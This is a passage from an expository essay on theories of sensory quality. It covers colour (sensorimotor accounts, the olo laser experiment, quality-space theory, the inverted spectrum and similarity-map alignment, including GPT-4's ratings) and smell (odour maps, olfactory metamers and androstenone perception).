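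Churchland's account does best on the similarity task. If it is right, the distances between sensations follow from the activity of neurons, even for colours that people had not reported. On the simplicity task, it has the same trouble with pure hues as opponent coding. For the existence task, Churchland identifies sensations with neural states, so Graziano's Arrow B poses no problem. But the unseen red and green discs in the masking experiment by Kentridge and colleagues presumably put opponent neurons into different states too. Churchland must say either that the participants had colour sensations they were unaware of or that a state must meet some further condition to count as a sensation. An attention schema could be that condition, but then a state's point in the space would not be enough to make it a sensation.

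### O'Regan and what surfaces do to light

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan locates the quality of red at least partly outside the brain. According to his sensorimotor account, experiencing red means engaging with something that changes light in a particular way and having a practical grasp of how it does so. When the woman turns her apple towards the window or carries it under a lamp, the light reaching her eyes changes as it would for other red things, not as it would for green ones.

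Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities in reflection properties*, turned this idea into mathematics. Let u stand for the three cone responses to the light falling on a surface, and v for the three responses to the light the surface reflects. They found that for natural lights, the relation between the two is very close to

v = A u

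where A is a table of nine numbers, a three-by-three matrix, that belongs to the surface. This isn't obvious, because two lights with the same u can contain different wavelengths and the same surface might reflect them differently. Natural lights vary in few enough ways that this hardly matters.

For most surfaces, a suitable choice of axes reduces the nine numbers to three, which mathematicians call the eigenvalues of A. The surface then multiplies each of three components of the light by its own factor. These components are mixtures of the cone responses, not the responses themselves. Here are two idealised surfaces under two different lights:

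| Surface | Factors | Reflects from (100, 100, 100) | Reflects from (120, 90, 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownish | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 60, 50, 40 | 72, 45, 28 |
| Red | 0.6, 0, 0 | 60, 0, 0 | 72, 0, 0 |

When the light changes, the brownish surface reflects a different mixture, while the red one reflects a different amount of the same mixture. Philipona and O'Regan call a surface singular when one or two of its factors are close to zero, because it then changes light in a simpler way than most surfaces do. Real surfaces are singular only to a degree, so the two researchers devised an index of how singular each one is.

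Philipona and O'Regan calculated the index for a set of standard coloured chips and compared it with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of many languages named such chips. The most singular chips tended to be the ones people named most often. They conclude that the special status of these colours comes from natural light, surfaces and cone pigments, not from the brain's wiring.

In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, Kent Johnson and Wayne Wright object that the index is mathematically and empirically faulty, and that the comparison with the survey lacks a quantitative analysis. Philipona and O'Regan answer in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that these criticisms rest on misunderstandings, including misunderstandings of elementary mathematics. The objection about the comparison seems more important, because two maps with a few peaks each can look alike by chance, and a reader needs to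 know how often that would happen. A later model produced a similar match using a simpler measure of singularity, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the original index.

This account does better than opponent coding on the simplicity task, because it offers a reason why red might seem purer than orange, namely that red surfaces behave more simply. It still needs to explain how simple behaviour comes to look simple, especially since someone can see that a card is red without moving it or changing the light.

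Afterimages raise another difficulty, because they have a colour although no surface of that colour is there. O'Regan could say that the brain responds to them as it would to a surface with that colour. This is plausible, but it makes the quality depend on brain activity at that moment, which brings the account closer to Churchland's. As for the existence task, a robot with a camera and an arm could learn the same laws, and could even find that red things obey a simpler law. A realist will ask why mastering the laws should feel like anything to the robot, or to the woman.

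### Olo

Fong and colleagues found a way to change the signals from the cones without relying on fatigue. Ordinary light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L or S cones, because the cones respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths. The researchers wanted to stimulate M cones alone, and they called the colour this would produce "olo", after its ideal L, M and S proportions of 0, 1 and 0.

The researchers first mapped a patch of each person's retina and identified the type of each of its 1,000 to 2,000 cones. During the experiment, an almost invisible infrared beam tracked the eye's tiny movements while a laser delivered about 100,000 pulses of light a second, each aimed at a chosen cone. The person looked at a fixed point and saw a small coloured square, 0.9 degrees wide, 4 degrees to one side of it.

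Five people made 222 colour matches. In the crucial ones, they compared olo with light of nearly a single wavelength, which is the most saturated light that natural vision allows. They could change the wavelength and brightness of this light and add white to either square. Every subject had to add white to olo before the two matched, so olo was more saturated than the purest natural light of a similar hue. The best matches were at 501 to 512 nanometres, in the teal part of the spectrum. On a saturation scale of 1 to 4, the subjects always rated olo 4 and rated the teal lights 2.9 on average.

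In the control trials, the researchers aimed each pulse about two cones away from its target. The colour moved back towards the ordinary colour of the laser, as they expected. In another test, subjects identified the direction of a red line on an olo background, and their performance fell to chance when the pulses missed. This makes it unlikely that the subjects saw olo only because they hoped to.

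The experiment has weaknesses. Three of the five subjects were co-authors, who didn't know which condition they were in but did know the purpose of the study. The square didn't look uniform, and the researchers told subjects to match the part that looked least like the laser. The researchers also estimate that only a third of the light absorbed by cones went into the intended cell, and the rest into its neighbours. The subjects therefore saw only an approximation of olo, and nobody knows how pure M stimulation would look.

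Other vision scientists mostly accept the measurements but question whether olo is a new colour. "It is not a new color," John Barbur said, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Say They've Discovered a New Color*. He considers it a more saturated green. Ren Ng, a co-author and subject, compares olo to seeing an intense red after a lifetime of pale pinks. In Gonville & Caius College's article, Mollon agrees with Barbur that the hue isn't new, and suspects that people could see something similar by adapting to the complementary colour and then looking at a blue-green light. This is Churchland's method for producing a hyperbolic colour. The matching test used for olo would be a good way to check Mollon's suggestion, although Fong and colleagues warn that colours produced by adaptation fade too quickly to measure precisely.

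Barbur and Ng hardly disagree about the colour signals. Olo lies in a familiar direction from grey but further out than any natural light. If the greenish light in the table stimulated only M cones, L − M would fall from −10 to −60. Whether to call olo a new colour depends on whether a new colour needs a new hue or only a new saturation.

The quality of a colour depends on how the visual system compares each cone with the others, so M cones don't contain a teal quality that other cones normally hide. Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018), in *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, aimed spots of light at individual cones and asked people what colour they saw. Most L and M cones consistently gave white, and a smaller group gave a hue. A flash in one M cone can therefore look white, while pulses in hundreds of them look teal.

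### Predicting a colour that nobody has seen

Olo and the chimerical colours partly meet the demand that a theory of quality should cover colours nobody has yet seen. A theorist who explains why people find red indescribable already knows that they do and can adjust the explanation until it fits. Fong and colleagues, however, made a prediction that could have been wrong. If their subjects had matched olo to an ordinary teal without adding white, or called it orange, the accepted account of the cones would have been in doubt.

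A realist can accept all of this and reply that the predictions concern only structure. From them we can tell that olo will look more saturated than teal and similar to it in hue, but not how teal looks. Mary could make the same predictions without leaving her black-and-white room. Macpherson makes the more general point that an entirely different set of qualities, with the same relations to one another, would fit the physiology of opponent coding equally well. Ng's comment on olo lends this reply some support. The team had expected an unprecedented signal, he said, "but we didn't know what the brain would do with it".

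Anyone who has seen teal can form some idea of olo by imagining a stronger teal. With reddish green, according to Macpherson, people who took part in the experiments said they could imagine the colour only afterwards. If they really saw it, then being familiar with red and green, and knowing that the colour lies between them, had not been enough for them to know how it would look.

Churchland could answer that the realist wants something no identity provides. If a sensation is a pattern of neural activity, learning about the pattern from a textbook and having it in one's own visual system are two ways of knowing the same thing, and only the second lets a person imagine it. Macpherson grants that identity may seem the simplest explanation of why the neural map and the map of experience agree, though she lists several reasons why many philosophers resist it. The predictions can't decide between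 Churchland and the realist, because laws of nature that paired brain states with experiences would also lead us to expect a very saturated teal when the laser hits the M cones.

The realist's reply assumes that some other set of qualities could stand in exactly the same relations as the colours people see. If those relations turn out to be lopsided, for example with more distinguishable shades on one side of the colour circle than on the other, it will be harder to say what those other qualities could be.

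## Similarity judgements and the inverted spectrum

Researchers can find out how lopsided the relations between colours are by asking people how alike colours look. With enough answers, they can draw a quality space, a map in which the distance between two colours shows how different they look. Some philosophers think a colour's place on this map is all there is to its quality.

### From ratings to a map

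Suppose a woman rates pairs of coloured cards from 0, for cards that look the same, to 7, for cards that look extremely different. Here are some invented ratings:

| | Red | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Orange | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Blue | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A ruler and compass are enough to turn these ratings into a map. Red and orange go 3 centimetres apart. Green must be 5 centimetres from red and 4 from orange, which leaves two possible points, one on each side of the line between red and orange. Either works, because they give mirror images of the same map. Blue must be 4 centimetres from red and 3 from green, which also leaves two points, one 5 centimetres from orange and the other only 1.4. The first is correct, because the rating for blue and orange is 5. The four colours form the corners of a rectangle.

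Real ratings don't fit this neatly, so a computer moves the points around until the total misfit is as small as possible:

misfit = Σ (distance on the map − rating)²

The sum covers every rated pair. If a flat map fits badly, the computer can add dimensions. The finished map represents only distances, so rotating or reflecting it makes no difference. The robot that stores three numbers for each colour has the same limitation, since reversing a sign leaves all its answers unchanged.

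The method requires very little language. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children* (2025) used a version of the task with only four levels of similarity and a simple visual display, so that young children could do it.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, objects to maps that rely on people's judgements about their own experiences, because nobody can check those judgements independently. He would use just noticeable differences instead. Two colours are just noticeably different for someone if she can tell them apart but couldn't if they were physically any closer. An experimenter starts with one colour and works outwards in steps of this size until a further change makes the stimulus imperceptible, which marks the edge of the map. The experimenter knows which stimuli are physically different and so can check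 the participant's answers. The participant doesn't have to be aware of the colours if her guesses show that she can tell them apart.

Rosenthal's method is more objective, but it may not measure quite the same thing, because the number of small steps between red and green need not match how different the two colours seem to people. The similarity task is about how colours seem, so a map made from small steps would still have to agree at least roughly with people's ratings.

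### A quality as a place on the map

The philosopher Austen Clark developed a quality-space account in two books, published in 1993 and 2000. According to such accounts, an experience is of red and not of green because of its relations to other possible experiences. Rosenthal argues that colours seem indescribable only when we try to describe them one at a time. Describing red as "between orange and purple, and a long way from green" gives a good deal of information about it, and a full map would identify each shade by its unique location.

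Rosenthal defines a mental quality by its role in perception. The quality of red is whatever property of a person's mental state enables her to pick out red things. He therefore allows for unconscious qualities, since people can discriminate some things without being aware of them.

Awareness needs a separate explanation. Rosenthal says in *Qualities and Consciousness* that his account of qualities fits well with an independent theory of what makes a state conscious. For him, that theory is the higher-order thought theory, in which awareness comes from having a thought about the state. Berger and Brown also call the two theories independent but complementary in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*.

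Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that mental states have qualities in Rosenthal's sense, and argues that what remains of Rosenthal's insights leads to a simpler theory without higher-order thoughts. Andrew Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* raises a problem about the map of qualities. A person may see an apple as crimson when she looks straight at it, but merely as red, and not as any particular shade, when it is off to the side. No single point on a standard map corresponds to "merely red". A quality-space theory could use regions as well as points, but it would then need a way to determine how large a region an experience covers. This matters for the experiments in which people failed to notice that colour had gone from the edge of their view.

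### How a brain could use the map

An experimenter's map doesn't explain how the person herself can tell what red is like. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, with Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming, has proposed an explanation based on memory.

Lau and his colleagues begin with two features of the sensory cortex. Its coding is sparse, meaning that a simple stimulus excites only a few of the neurons, and smooth, meaning that similar stimuli excite overlapping groups of neurons. Scarlet, for example, shares many neurons with crimson but few with blue. If another part of the brain has information about which neurons are active and how those neurons are laid out, it also has information about how similar the present colour is to every other colour. Lau and his colleagues compare the location of the active neurons to an address.

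Brains need not work this way. The mantis shrimp apparently sorts colours into separate categories, so to the shrimp, red would be no more like purple than like green.

Lau and his colleagues suggest that areas at the front of the brain store the layout as an implicit memory, like a skill that someone has but can't put into words. They think the same areas also judge whether a sensory signal comes from the outside world, from imagination or from random noise. This judgement determines whether the person experiences seeing something, and the address determines what the experience is like.

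The proposal helps with the simplicity task as well as the similarity task. If people's grasp of red is an ability to compare it with other colours, we should expect them to be good at saying what red resembles but bad at saying what it is. But the claim that the front of the brain stores a map of colour is still a hypothesis, and the sensory areas might contain everything needed for the comparison.

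### An attention schema in place of the higher-order thought

Because Rosenthal's two theories are independent, someone could keep the quality space and replace the higher-order thought with an attention schema. The woman's visual system would place the apple's colour in this space, near orange and far from green. Her attention schema would represent her as aware of whatever is at that position.

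The combination would fill the gap that Mudrik and colleagues marked with a question mark. Other theories have a similar gap, and Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, note that computational theories of consciousness have said little about quality. Together, the two parts could explain why red seems closer to orange than to green, why people claim to be aware of all three in the same way, and why a masked disc can affect a button press without the person reporting any colour. The combination would also settle what Graziano left unclear when he placed qualia in the "union" of two models, because the quality would already be in the visual model and the schema would add only the awareness.

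Lau and his colleagues' account suggests how the two parts might be connected. They point out that the brain areas that direct attention send signals back to particular sensory neurons, and so must have some information about what those neurons represent. A system for controlling attention therefore needs something like addresses anyway. An attention schema could use an address to indicate what the woman is attending to without containing a description of red.

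Graziano and colleagues proposed that the attention schema could link several theories, but higher-order theorists are not keen on the idea. Rosenthal (2020), in *Competing models of consciousness*, replied that the theories are rivals. Richard Brown and LeDoux, in *Higher-order memory schema and consciousness experience* (2020), say that a higher-order theory requires the brain to represent again what its lower levels represent, whereas Graziano denies that the attention schema represents the visual stimulus a second time. They would limit the attention schema to helping assemble and maintain the lower-level states, and would use higher-order theory to explain subjective experience.

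Suppose the woman's visual system represents red but her higher-order thought wrongly represents her as seeing orange. On Rosenthal's theory, what it is like for her depends on the thought, so it would be like seeing orange. An attention schema that only indicates an address can't make this mistake, although it could indicate the wrong object. Evidence that such an error changes how a colour looks while the visual system's map stays the same would favour Rosenthal's theory. Without such evidence, the attention schema has the advantage of needing less information.

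Realists about experience also object to the quality space itself, and their objection would apply whatever theory of awareness we combined it with.

### Violets and marigolds

John Locke described the inverted spectrum in the 17th century, in a passage that Conscious Entities quotes. He supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and could sort flowers equally well. Locke thought the difference could never be discovered, and mentioned it only to argue that neither man's ideas would be false.

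The modern version of the inverted spectrum usually swaps red and green. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, its popularity owes much to papers by Shoemaker in 1982 and Block in 1990.

The four cards show why this is a problem for quality-space theories. Suppose another woman's experiences of red and green are swapped, and so are her experiences of orange and blue. When she compares the red and orange cards, she has the experiences that green and blue cards give other people. Those differ by 3, and so do red and orange, so she gives a rating of 3. Her ratings of every other pair also match the first woman's, so their maps are identical. If their experiences still differ, a quality must be more than a place on the map.

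### A lopsided map

The swap works because the rectangle is symmetrical. Suppose we add a yellow card that the first woman rates at 2 from orange. Since the swap exchanges orange with blue, the second woman's experience of yellow would have to differ from blue by 2. If no such colour exists, at least one of her ratings will differ from the first woman's and reveal the swap.

The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued that the colours people see are asymmetrical in several ways. For instance, people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. Dark blue looks blue, but dark yellow looks brown or olive. Someone whose blue and yellow were swapped should therefore describe dark surfaces in strange ways.

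In 1999, the psychologist Stephen Palmer systematically examined the possible colour swaps and concluded that reversing the rainbow would be detectable, but that three other swaps might not be. One exchanges only red and green. Another exchanges blue with yellow and also black with white, because the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. The third makes all of these exchanges. Whether even these swaps would go unnoticed depends on how much weight we give to colour categories. Swapping red and green would turn orange into a yellowish green, and English has an everyday word for orange but none for yellowish green. Someone with the swap should find it odd that this colour has its own word if people have the word because of how orange looks, but she might not if they have it for other reasons, such as the colours of common foods.

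Palmer also described a general limit, which he called the isomorphism constraint. Behaviour can show that two people's colour experiences stand in the same relations to one another, but not that the experiences themselves are the same. Robert Van Gulick answers in *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) that functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, can accept this limit. He adds that colour experience depends on relations outside the colour space. Red might be tied to warmth or alarm in a way that green isn't, for example, and each tie would make an undetected swap harder.

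The lopsidedness of human colour space makes it unlikely that a neighbour with normal colour vision secretly sees strawberries as green, but it doesn't answer the objection. The objection was about what a quality is, so an imaginary case is enough. A realist can describe creatures whose colour space is perfectly symmetrical, like the two robots with opposite signs, and ask whether a swap between them would make a difference. She can also keep the human colour space and suppose, as Macpherson suggested, that somebody has an entirely unfamiliar set of qualities arranged in the same lopsided way.

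Conscious Entities goes further and says that the symmetry never mattered, because the relations belong to the physical colours and not to the qualities. On this view, we could replace the quality of yellow with that of orange, or even with the smell of violets, and nobody would notice. But a woman who smelled violets whenever she looked at a lemon would then still call the lemon similar in colour to a marigold, so her judgements would have nothing to do with how her experiences felt. Graziano's argument against feelings that have no effects would apply in full. The suggestion of an unfamiliar but equally lopsided set of qualities avoids this problem, because those qualities could still guide judgements of similarity.

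Some philosophers accept the inverted spectrum but draw the opposite conclusion. Schoettle, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*, imagines a person who says every day, "Wow! The colors of everything have switched again today." The person and the surroundings are physically identical each day, yet the content of their beliefs about colour is inverted. Schoettle takes this to support the view that similarity and difference are fundamental, and that there is no redness apart from the particular things people call red. A realist is unlikely to agree, because she thinks the redness itself has switched.

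### Matching maps without colour names

Until recently, researchers who compared two people's colour maps usually assumed that one person's red corresponded to the other's red, which the inverted spectrum calls into question. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) compared maps without that assumption.

The researchers used 93 colours, which make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Online participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked. After removing careless participants, the researchers had ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, most of them probably red-green colour-blind. The colour-blind participants reported their own colour blindness, and the researchers checked it with a test in which people look for numbers hidden in patterns of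 dots.

No one rated more than 162 different pairs, so the researchers combined the ratings of 128 people at a time to make a map. A computer then tried to lay one group's map over another's without knowing which point was which colour. It looked for the pairing of points with the smallest mismatch:

mismatch = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j on the first map, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l on the second. Γᵢₖ is how strongly the pairing links i with k. If the computer links red with green and orange with blue, for example, it compares the distance from red to orange on one map with the distance from green to blue on the other. The computer made 200 attempts for each pair of maps, and the researchers chose the best one before checking which colours it had matched. They repeated this for 20 random pairs of groups in each comparison.

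| Maps compared | Same colour was the likeliest match | Same colour was among the five likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Two typical groups | 51% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 95% |
| One typical and one colour-blind group | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The computer usually found either the right colour or a close neighbour when both groups had typical colour vision. It did little better than chance when one group was typical and the other colour-blind, although the two maps were broadly similar. In the pair of maps the researchers describe in detail, the correlation between the distances between colours was 0.66. The main difference was that reddish and greenish colours were close together on the colour-blind map.

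The results are good evidence that the map is lopsided. On the rectangle of four colours, the right pairing and the swapped one both have a mismatch of zero, so the computer could not choose between them by mismatch. With the 93 colours, it found roughly the right pairing every time it compared two typical groups. However, some of the lopsidedness could come from the choice of colours. A set with more light yellows than dark blues, for example, would by itself help the computer tell the two ends apart.

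The ratings might also reflect what people know about colour words. All the participants were native English speakers, and someone might rate two pinks as similar partly because both are called pink. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. But colour-blind people know the same words, and presumably know that others find red and green very different. Their map still puts those colours close together, so their ratings must have depended at least partly on what they saw.

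The study can't detect an individual with an inverted spectrum. Each map is an average over many people, and the researchers estimate that a reliable map of one person would take more than 4,000 ratings. Even then, a person whose experiences were swapped without changing any distance on the map would produce an ordinary map. Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structures as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but say that a match may not be sufficient.

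Press coverage was less careful. Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, quotes a magazine that called the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same experiences of colour. Allen objects that two people could have the same structure and still see every colour differently. His objection to the magazine is fair, but the researchers had already granted this possibility.

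### A match without colour vision

Allen also points out that language models can produce a similar structure. Kawakita and colleagues had found this in earlier work with GPT-4, whose ratings produced a map that a computer could align with the map of people with typical colour vision. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* reports that the match with colour-blind people failed, with only 1.08% of colours paired correctly. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but one case of a match without colour vision is enough for the argument.

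Such a model can work from colour codes, which are numbers for how much red, green and blue light a screen should give out. Without seeing anything, it could have calculated similarities from these numbers or learned from text that orange is like red.

The match between GPT-4's similarity judgements and those of people with typical vision is a problem for anyone who says that a table of similarities is all there is to colour. If that were so, GPT-4 would have the colour qualities of people with typical vision, while colour-blind people, who really do see, would not. Few people would accept that, and Kawakita and colleagues don't claim it.

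This is much less of a problem for Rosenthal, because he defines qualities by what they do in perception. On his theory, a system has a quality of red only if it has a state that lets it tell red things from others when they are in front of it. A program that compares codes has no such state, however good its ratings are. A camera connected to a program that sorts fruit might have one, and Rosenthal could then say that the camera had a quality without being aware of it. The realist would ask why we should call that state a quality if there is nothing it is like to be the camera.

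## Smell: receptors, odour maps and the limits of prediction

Fong and colleagues could predict olo because vision scientists know how three types of cone respond to light and how the visual system compares their responses. Nobody can yet predict the smell of coffee in the same way. Researchers can predict fairly well how a molecule will smell, or how alike two mixtures will smell, but they do so mostly by finding statistical patterns in people's reports of other smells.

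### Around 400 receptors in place of three cones

People have around 400 types of odour receptor. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* explains that each type can respond to many kinds of molecule, and each kind of molecule can activate more than one type. A single receptor's response is therefore ambiguous, like a single cone's. If one molecule activates receptors 1, 2 and 5 and another activates receptors 2, 5 and 9, the brain can tell them apart only by comparing receptors. Even if each type could only be on or off, 400 types would allow about 10¹²⁰ combinations, whereas three types would allow eight.

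Besides the number of receptors, prediction is difficult because molecules can't be arranged along a line as wavelengths can. Scientists can measure a cone's sensitivity at several wavelengths and fill in the rest, but similar molecules needn't smell similar. *Hierarchies of smell* gives examples in which adding one methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) leaves the smell unchanged, and others in which it removes the smell altogether. Smell can also change with concentration. *Science is perception* mentions a molecule whose smell turns abruptly from grapefruit to sulphur.

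Early researchers looked for primary odours, partly by studying people who couldn't smell particular molecules. According to *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, this did not produce a general way to measure smell. *Odors as cognitive constructs* quotes the psychologist Susan Schiffman's conclusion that adjectives could not give a stable ordering of odour quality. Smell still has no agreed set of axes like the reddish–greenish and yellowish–bluish axes of colour.

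### Mixtures that smell the same

Ravia, Snitz and colleagues (2020), in *A measure of smell enables the creation of olfactory metamers*, set out to calculate how alike two mixtures smell without first working out what the receptors do. They described each molecule by 21 physical and chemical properties. To describe a mixture, they added up the numbers for its ingredients, giving more weight to those that smelled stronger. We can picture the resulting list of 21 numbers as an arrow, and the predicted difference between two mixtures is the angle between their arrows:

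angle = arccos[(u · v) / (|u| × |v|)]

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. With two properties instead of 21, the angle between the mixtures (3, 4) and (4, 3) would be arccos(24/25), or about 0.28 radians. The angle between (3, 4) and (6, 8) would be zero, because the angle depends only on the proportions.

The researchers set the weights using one group of mixtures and tested the measure on 14 new mixtures made from other molecules. The correlation between the angle and people's similarity ratings was −0.76, or −0.69 without the trials that compared a mixture with itself. The second figure is fairer, and it means the angle accounted for nearly half of the variation in the ratings. A perfumer also supplied formulas for rose, violet and asafoetida, a foul-smelling resin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measure gave violet and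 rose a similarity of 0.75, and people gave them 0.79. For rose and asafoetida, the figures were 0.26 and 0.21.

Ravia and colleagues then looked for the olfactory equivalent of colour metamers: mixtures that smell the same but have no ingredients in common. They made 40 pairs of mixtures with no shared ingredients, eight pairs at each of five angles, and asked people whether two jars smelled the same. People generally found pairs with larger angles easier to tell apart. As a group, they could not distinguish three of the pairs. When the researchers retested one of these three pairs on 24 people, only three people could tell the mixtures apart, and they barely could.

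This result is impressive, but the measure doesn't reliably produce metamers. The three successes were among the 24 pairs with angles of 0.05 radians or less, so people could distinguish most of the pairs that should have been hardest to tell apart. Pairs at the smallest angle, 0.0125 radians, were no harder to distinguish than those at 0.025, and the researchers say they cannot explain why. Colour matches follow from the responses of the cones, whereas the angle contains no information about receptors, so a failed prediction gives little indication of what went wrong.

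### A neural network's map of odours

Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a neural network to predict words for a molecule's smell from its atoms and the bonds between them. The network learned which molecular features matter from about 5,000 molecules that perfume and flavour catalogues had labelled with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". Just before its output, the network represents each molecule by 256 numbers, which give the molecule's position on an odour map. Jasmine smells lie close to other floral smells on this map and far from meaty ones.

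For the main test, the researchers trained a panel of at least 15 people to rate smells with 55 words, then had them smell and rate 400 molecules that were new to the network. They later dropped 77, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was impure. For 53% of the remaining 323 molecules, the network's prediction from molecular structure alone was closer to the panel's average rating than the median panellist's rating was. An older method achieved this for 41%.

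The network did well on "garlic" and "fishy", which have clear chemical causes in sulphur and amines. Its worst word was "musk", which applies to at least five distinct classes of molecule. Lee and colleagues also built 41 sets of three molecules in which the two with similar structures smelled less alike than two with different structures. The network picked the pair that smelled more alike half the time, which is no better than chance, and the older method did so 19% of the time.

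Impurities caused problems for both the humans and the network. The researchers analysed 50 of their samples, many of them chosen because the ratings disagreed, and found that a contaminant was the real source of the smell in 15. One sample that the panel called buttery smelled of diacetyl, which has a familiar butter odour, rather than of the molecule on the label.

The map could not have placed the woman's coffee, because it covers single molecules and coffee is a mixture. It also leaves out concentration and differences between people. Lee and colleagues compare the map to the Munsell colour system, which gives every colour a position but can't predict how two colours will look when mixed.

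### Prediction in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has concentrated on mixtures. *From Molecules to Mixtures* (2025) extended the odour map with a network that combines the ingredients' positions into one position for the mixture. Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition in *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances*, in which 26 teams predicted how different two mixtures smell from each other. The teams trained their models on 507 pairs, and the organisers tested them on 46 hidden ones. The average of the six best models had a correlation with people's judgements about 50% higher than earlier methods, including the angle measure that Ravia and colleagues had started from. The organisers later tested the models on 50 new pairs.

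| Source of the prediction | Correlation, 46 hidden pairs | Correlation, 50 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All the features the teams used | 0.57 | About 0.47 |
| Only features based on predicted odour words | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Only the other features, such as chemical ones | 0.41 | Near chance |
| People's own consistency when tested twice | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The best method was to predict which words people would use for each ingredient and compare the mixtures on that basis. Satarifard and colleagues conclude that the hard step may be predicting how a single molecule smells, and that mixtures may not need separate principles. The figures are uncertain because they are based on only 46 and 50 pairs. All the pairs used a limited range of molecules, so it is not known whether the models would work for entirely new ones.

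The words a model predicts come from people's existing descriptions of smells, so the model can be accurate without explaining why a molecule smells fruity. However, there is some evidence that odour maps capture more than vocabulary. Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, found that the representation in Lee and colleagues' network could also predict the responses of receptors and neurons. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* (2026) reports that maps made by different methods share much of their structure.

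Designing a smell from the receptors would be closer to what Fong and colleagues did with cones. *Sensory Evaluation of a Receptor-Guided Mixture* (2026) describes an attempt to imitate the smell of methyl eugenol by adding other ingredients to eugenol, a related molecule. People judged the mixture to be closer to methyl eugenol than plain eugenol was, but it did not fully reproduce the target smell. So by late 2026 researchers could shift a smell towards a chosen target, but not with the precision that colour screens have had for decades.

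### Androstenone

All these models predict an average, but some molecules smell very different to different people. Androstenone is a steroid that occurs in the meat of male pigs. Some people say it smells of sweat and urine, some find it sweet or floral, and others smell nothing.

Keller, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception of sex steroid-derived odours*, traced part of this difference to one gene. When they exposed cultured cells carrying 337 different human odour receptors to androstenone, only the receptor OR7D4 responded strongly. It also responded to a closely related steroid but to none of 64 other odours. A common variant of the gene produces a receptor that hardly responds.

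The researchers then tested 412 people in New York. Of these, 255 had two copies of the usual working gene, 100 had one working copy and one impaired copy, and 10 had two impaired copies. Compared with people who had two working copies, those with only one rated androstenone as weaker and less unpleasant. They were less likely to call it "sickening" and more likely to say it smelled of vanilla.

The results don't show that OR7D4 is a receptor for a sickening smell, since some people with two impaired copies of the gene could smell androstenone and some with two working copies couldn't. Keller and colleagues suggest that OR7D4 works alongside other receptors and contributes to the offensive part of the smell. *From musk to body odor* (2022) confirmed that the gene matters, but its main variants predicted only 2.5% of the variation in how strong androstenone smelled to people. Sensitivity can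 also change while a person's genes stay the same. Gillmeister, Nagai and colleagues note in *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone* (2025) that repeated sniffing can help people who can't smell a particular odour.

The vanilla result needs some caution. People with one working copy also differed in two of the words they used for vanillin, the main source of vanilla's smell, although OR7D4 doesn't respond to it. Some of the difference may therefore come from how the groups happened to use words. People with fewer working receptors may also get a weaker signal, which could change the quality of the smell as a lower concentration does.

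Androstenone smells foul to one person and sweet to another, so the quality of a smell can't be in the molecule. Nor is it in a single receptor, just as teal isn't in an M cone. It probably lies in the pattern of activity across many receptors, together with what the brain does with that pattern. Unlike an inverted spectrum, the difference in how two people smell androstenone shows up when they are asked what they smell.

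### A quality space for smell

Rosenthal's theory allows for such differences because it defines a quality as a place in a map of what a person can tell apart, and each person can have their own map. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, chose smell as a hard test of the theory. Nobody had yet built a map of smells from just noticeable differences. They propose building one with mixtures, changing the proportions of the ingredients little by little until a person can tell the new mixture from the old one. An experimenter could then move in small steps from the smell of coffee to the smell of rose, even though no molecule lies halfway between two others.

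Young and colleagues expected the map to need many dimensions. They assume that a mixture usually smells intermediate between its ingredients, so two odours and their mixtures fill a line. Four odours then go at the corners of a square, and eight at the corners of a cube:

number of dimensions ≈ log₂(number of odours)

A thousand odours would need about 10 dimensions, and 100,000 would need about 17. The argument also assumes that no two different mixtures smell the same, and in 2014 nobody knew of any that did. But the diagonals of a square cross in the middle, so mixing the odours at one pair of opposite corners should give the same smell as mixing those at the other pair. Ravia and colleagues have since found pairs of different mixtures that smell the same, and they take them as evidence that smell has far fewer dimensions than people had thought.

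The theory gives two mixtures the same quality if nobody can tell them apart, so metamers don't threaten it. They are more of a problem for philosophers who think a smell's quality consists in what it represents. In *The intentionality of smell*, Lycan asks what a rose smell represents if three different molecular structures can all produce it. One could answer, in the spirit of Graziano's theory, that the olfactory model represents a simplified property that no molecule has, just as the visual system represents white light as pure.

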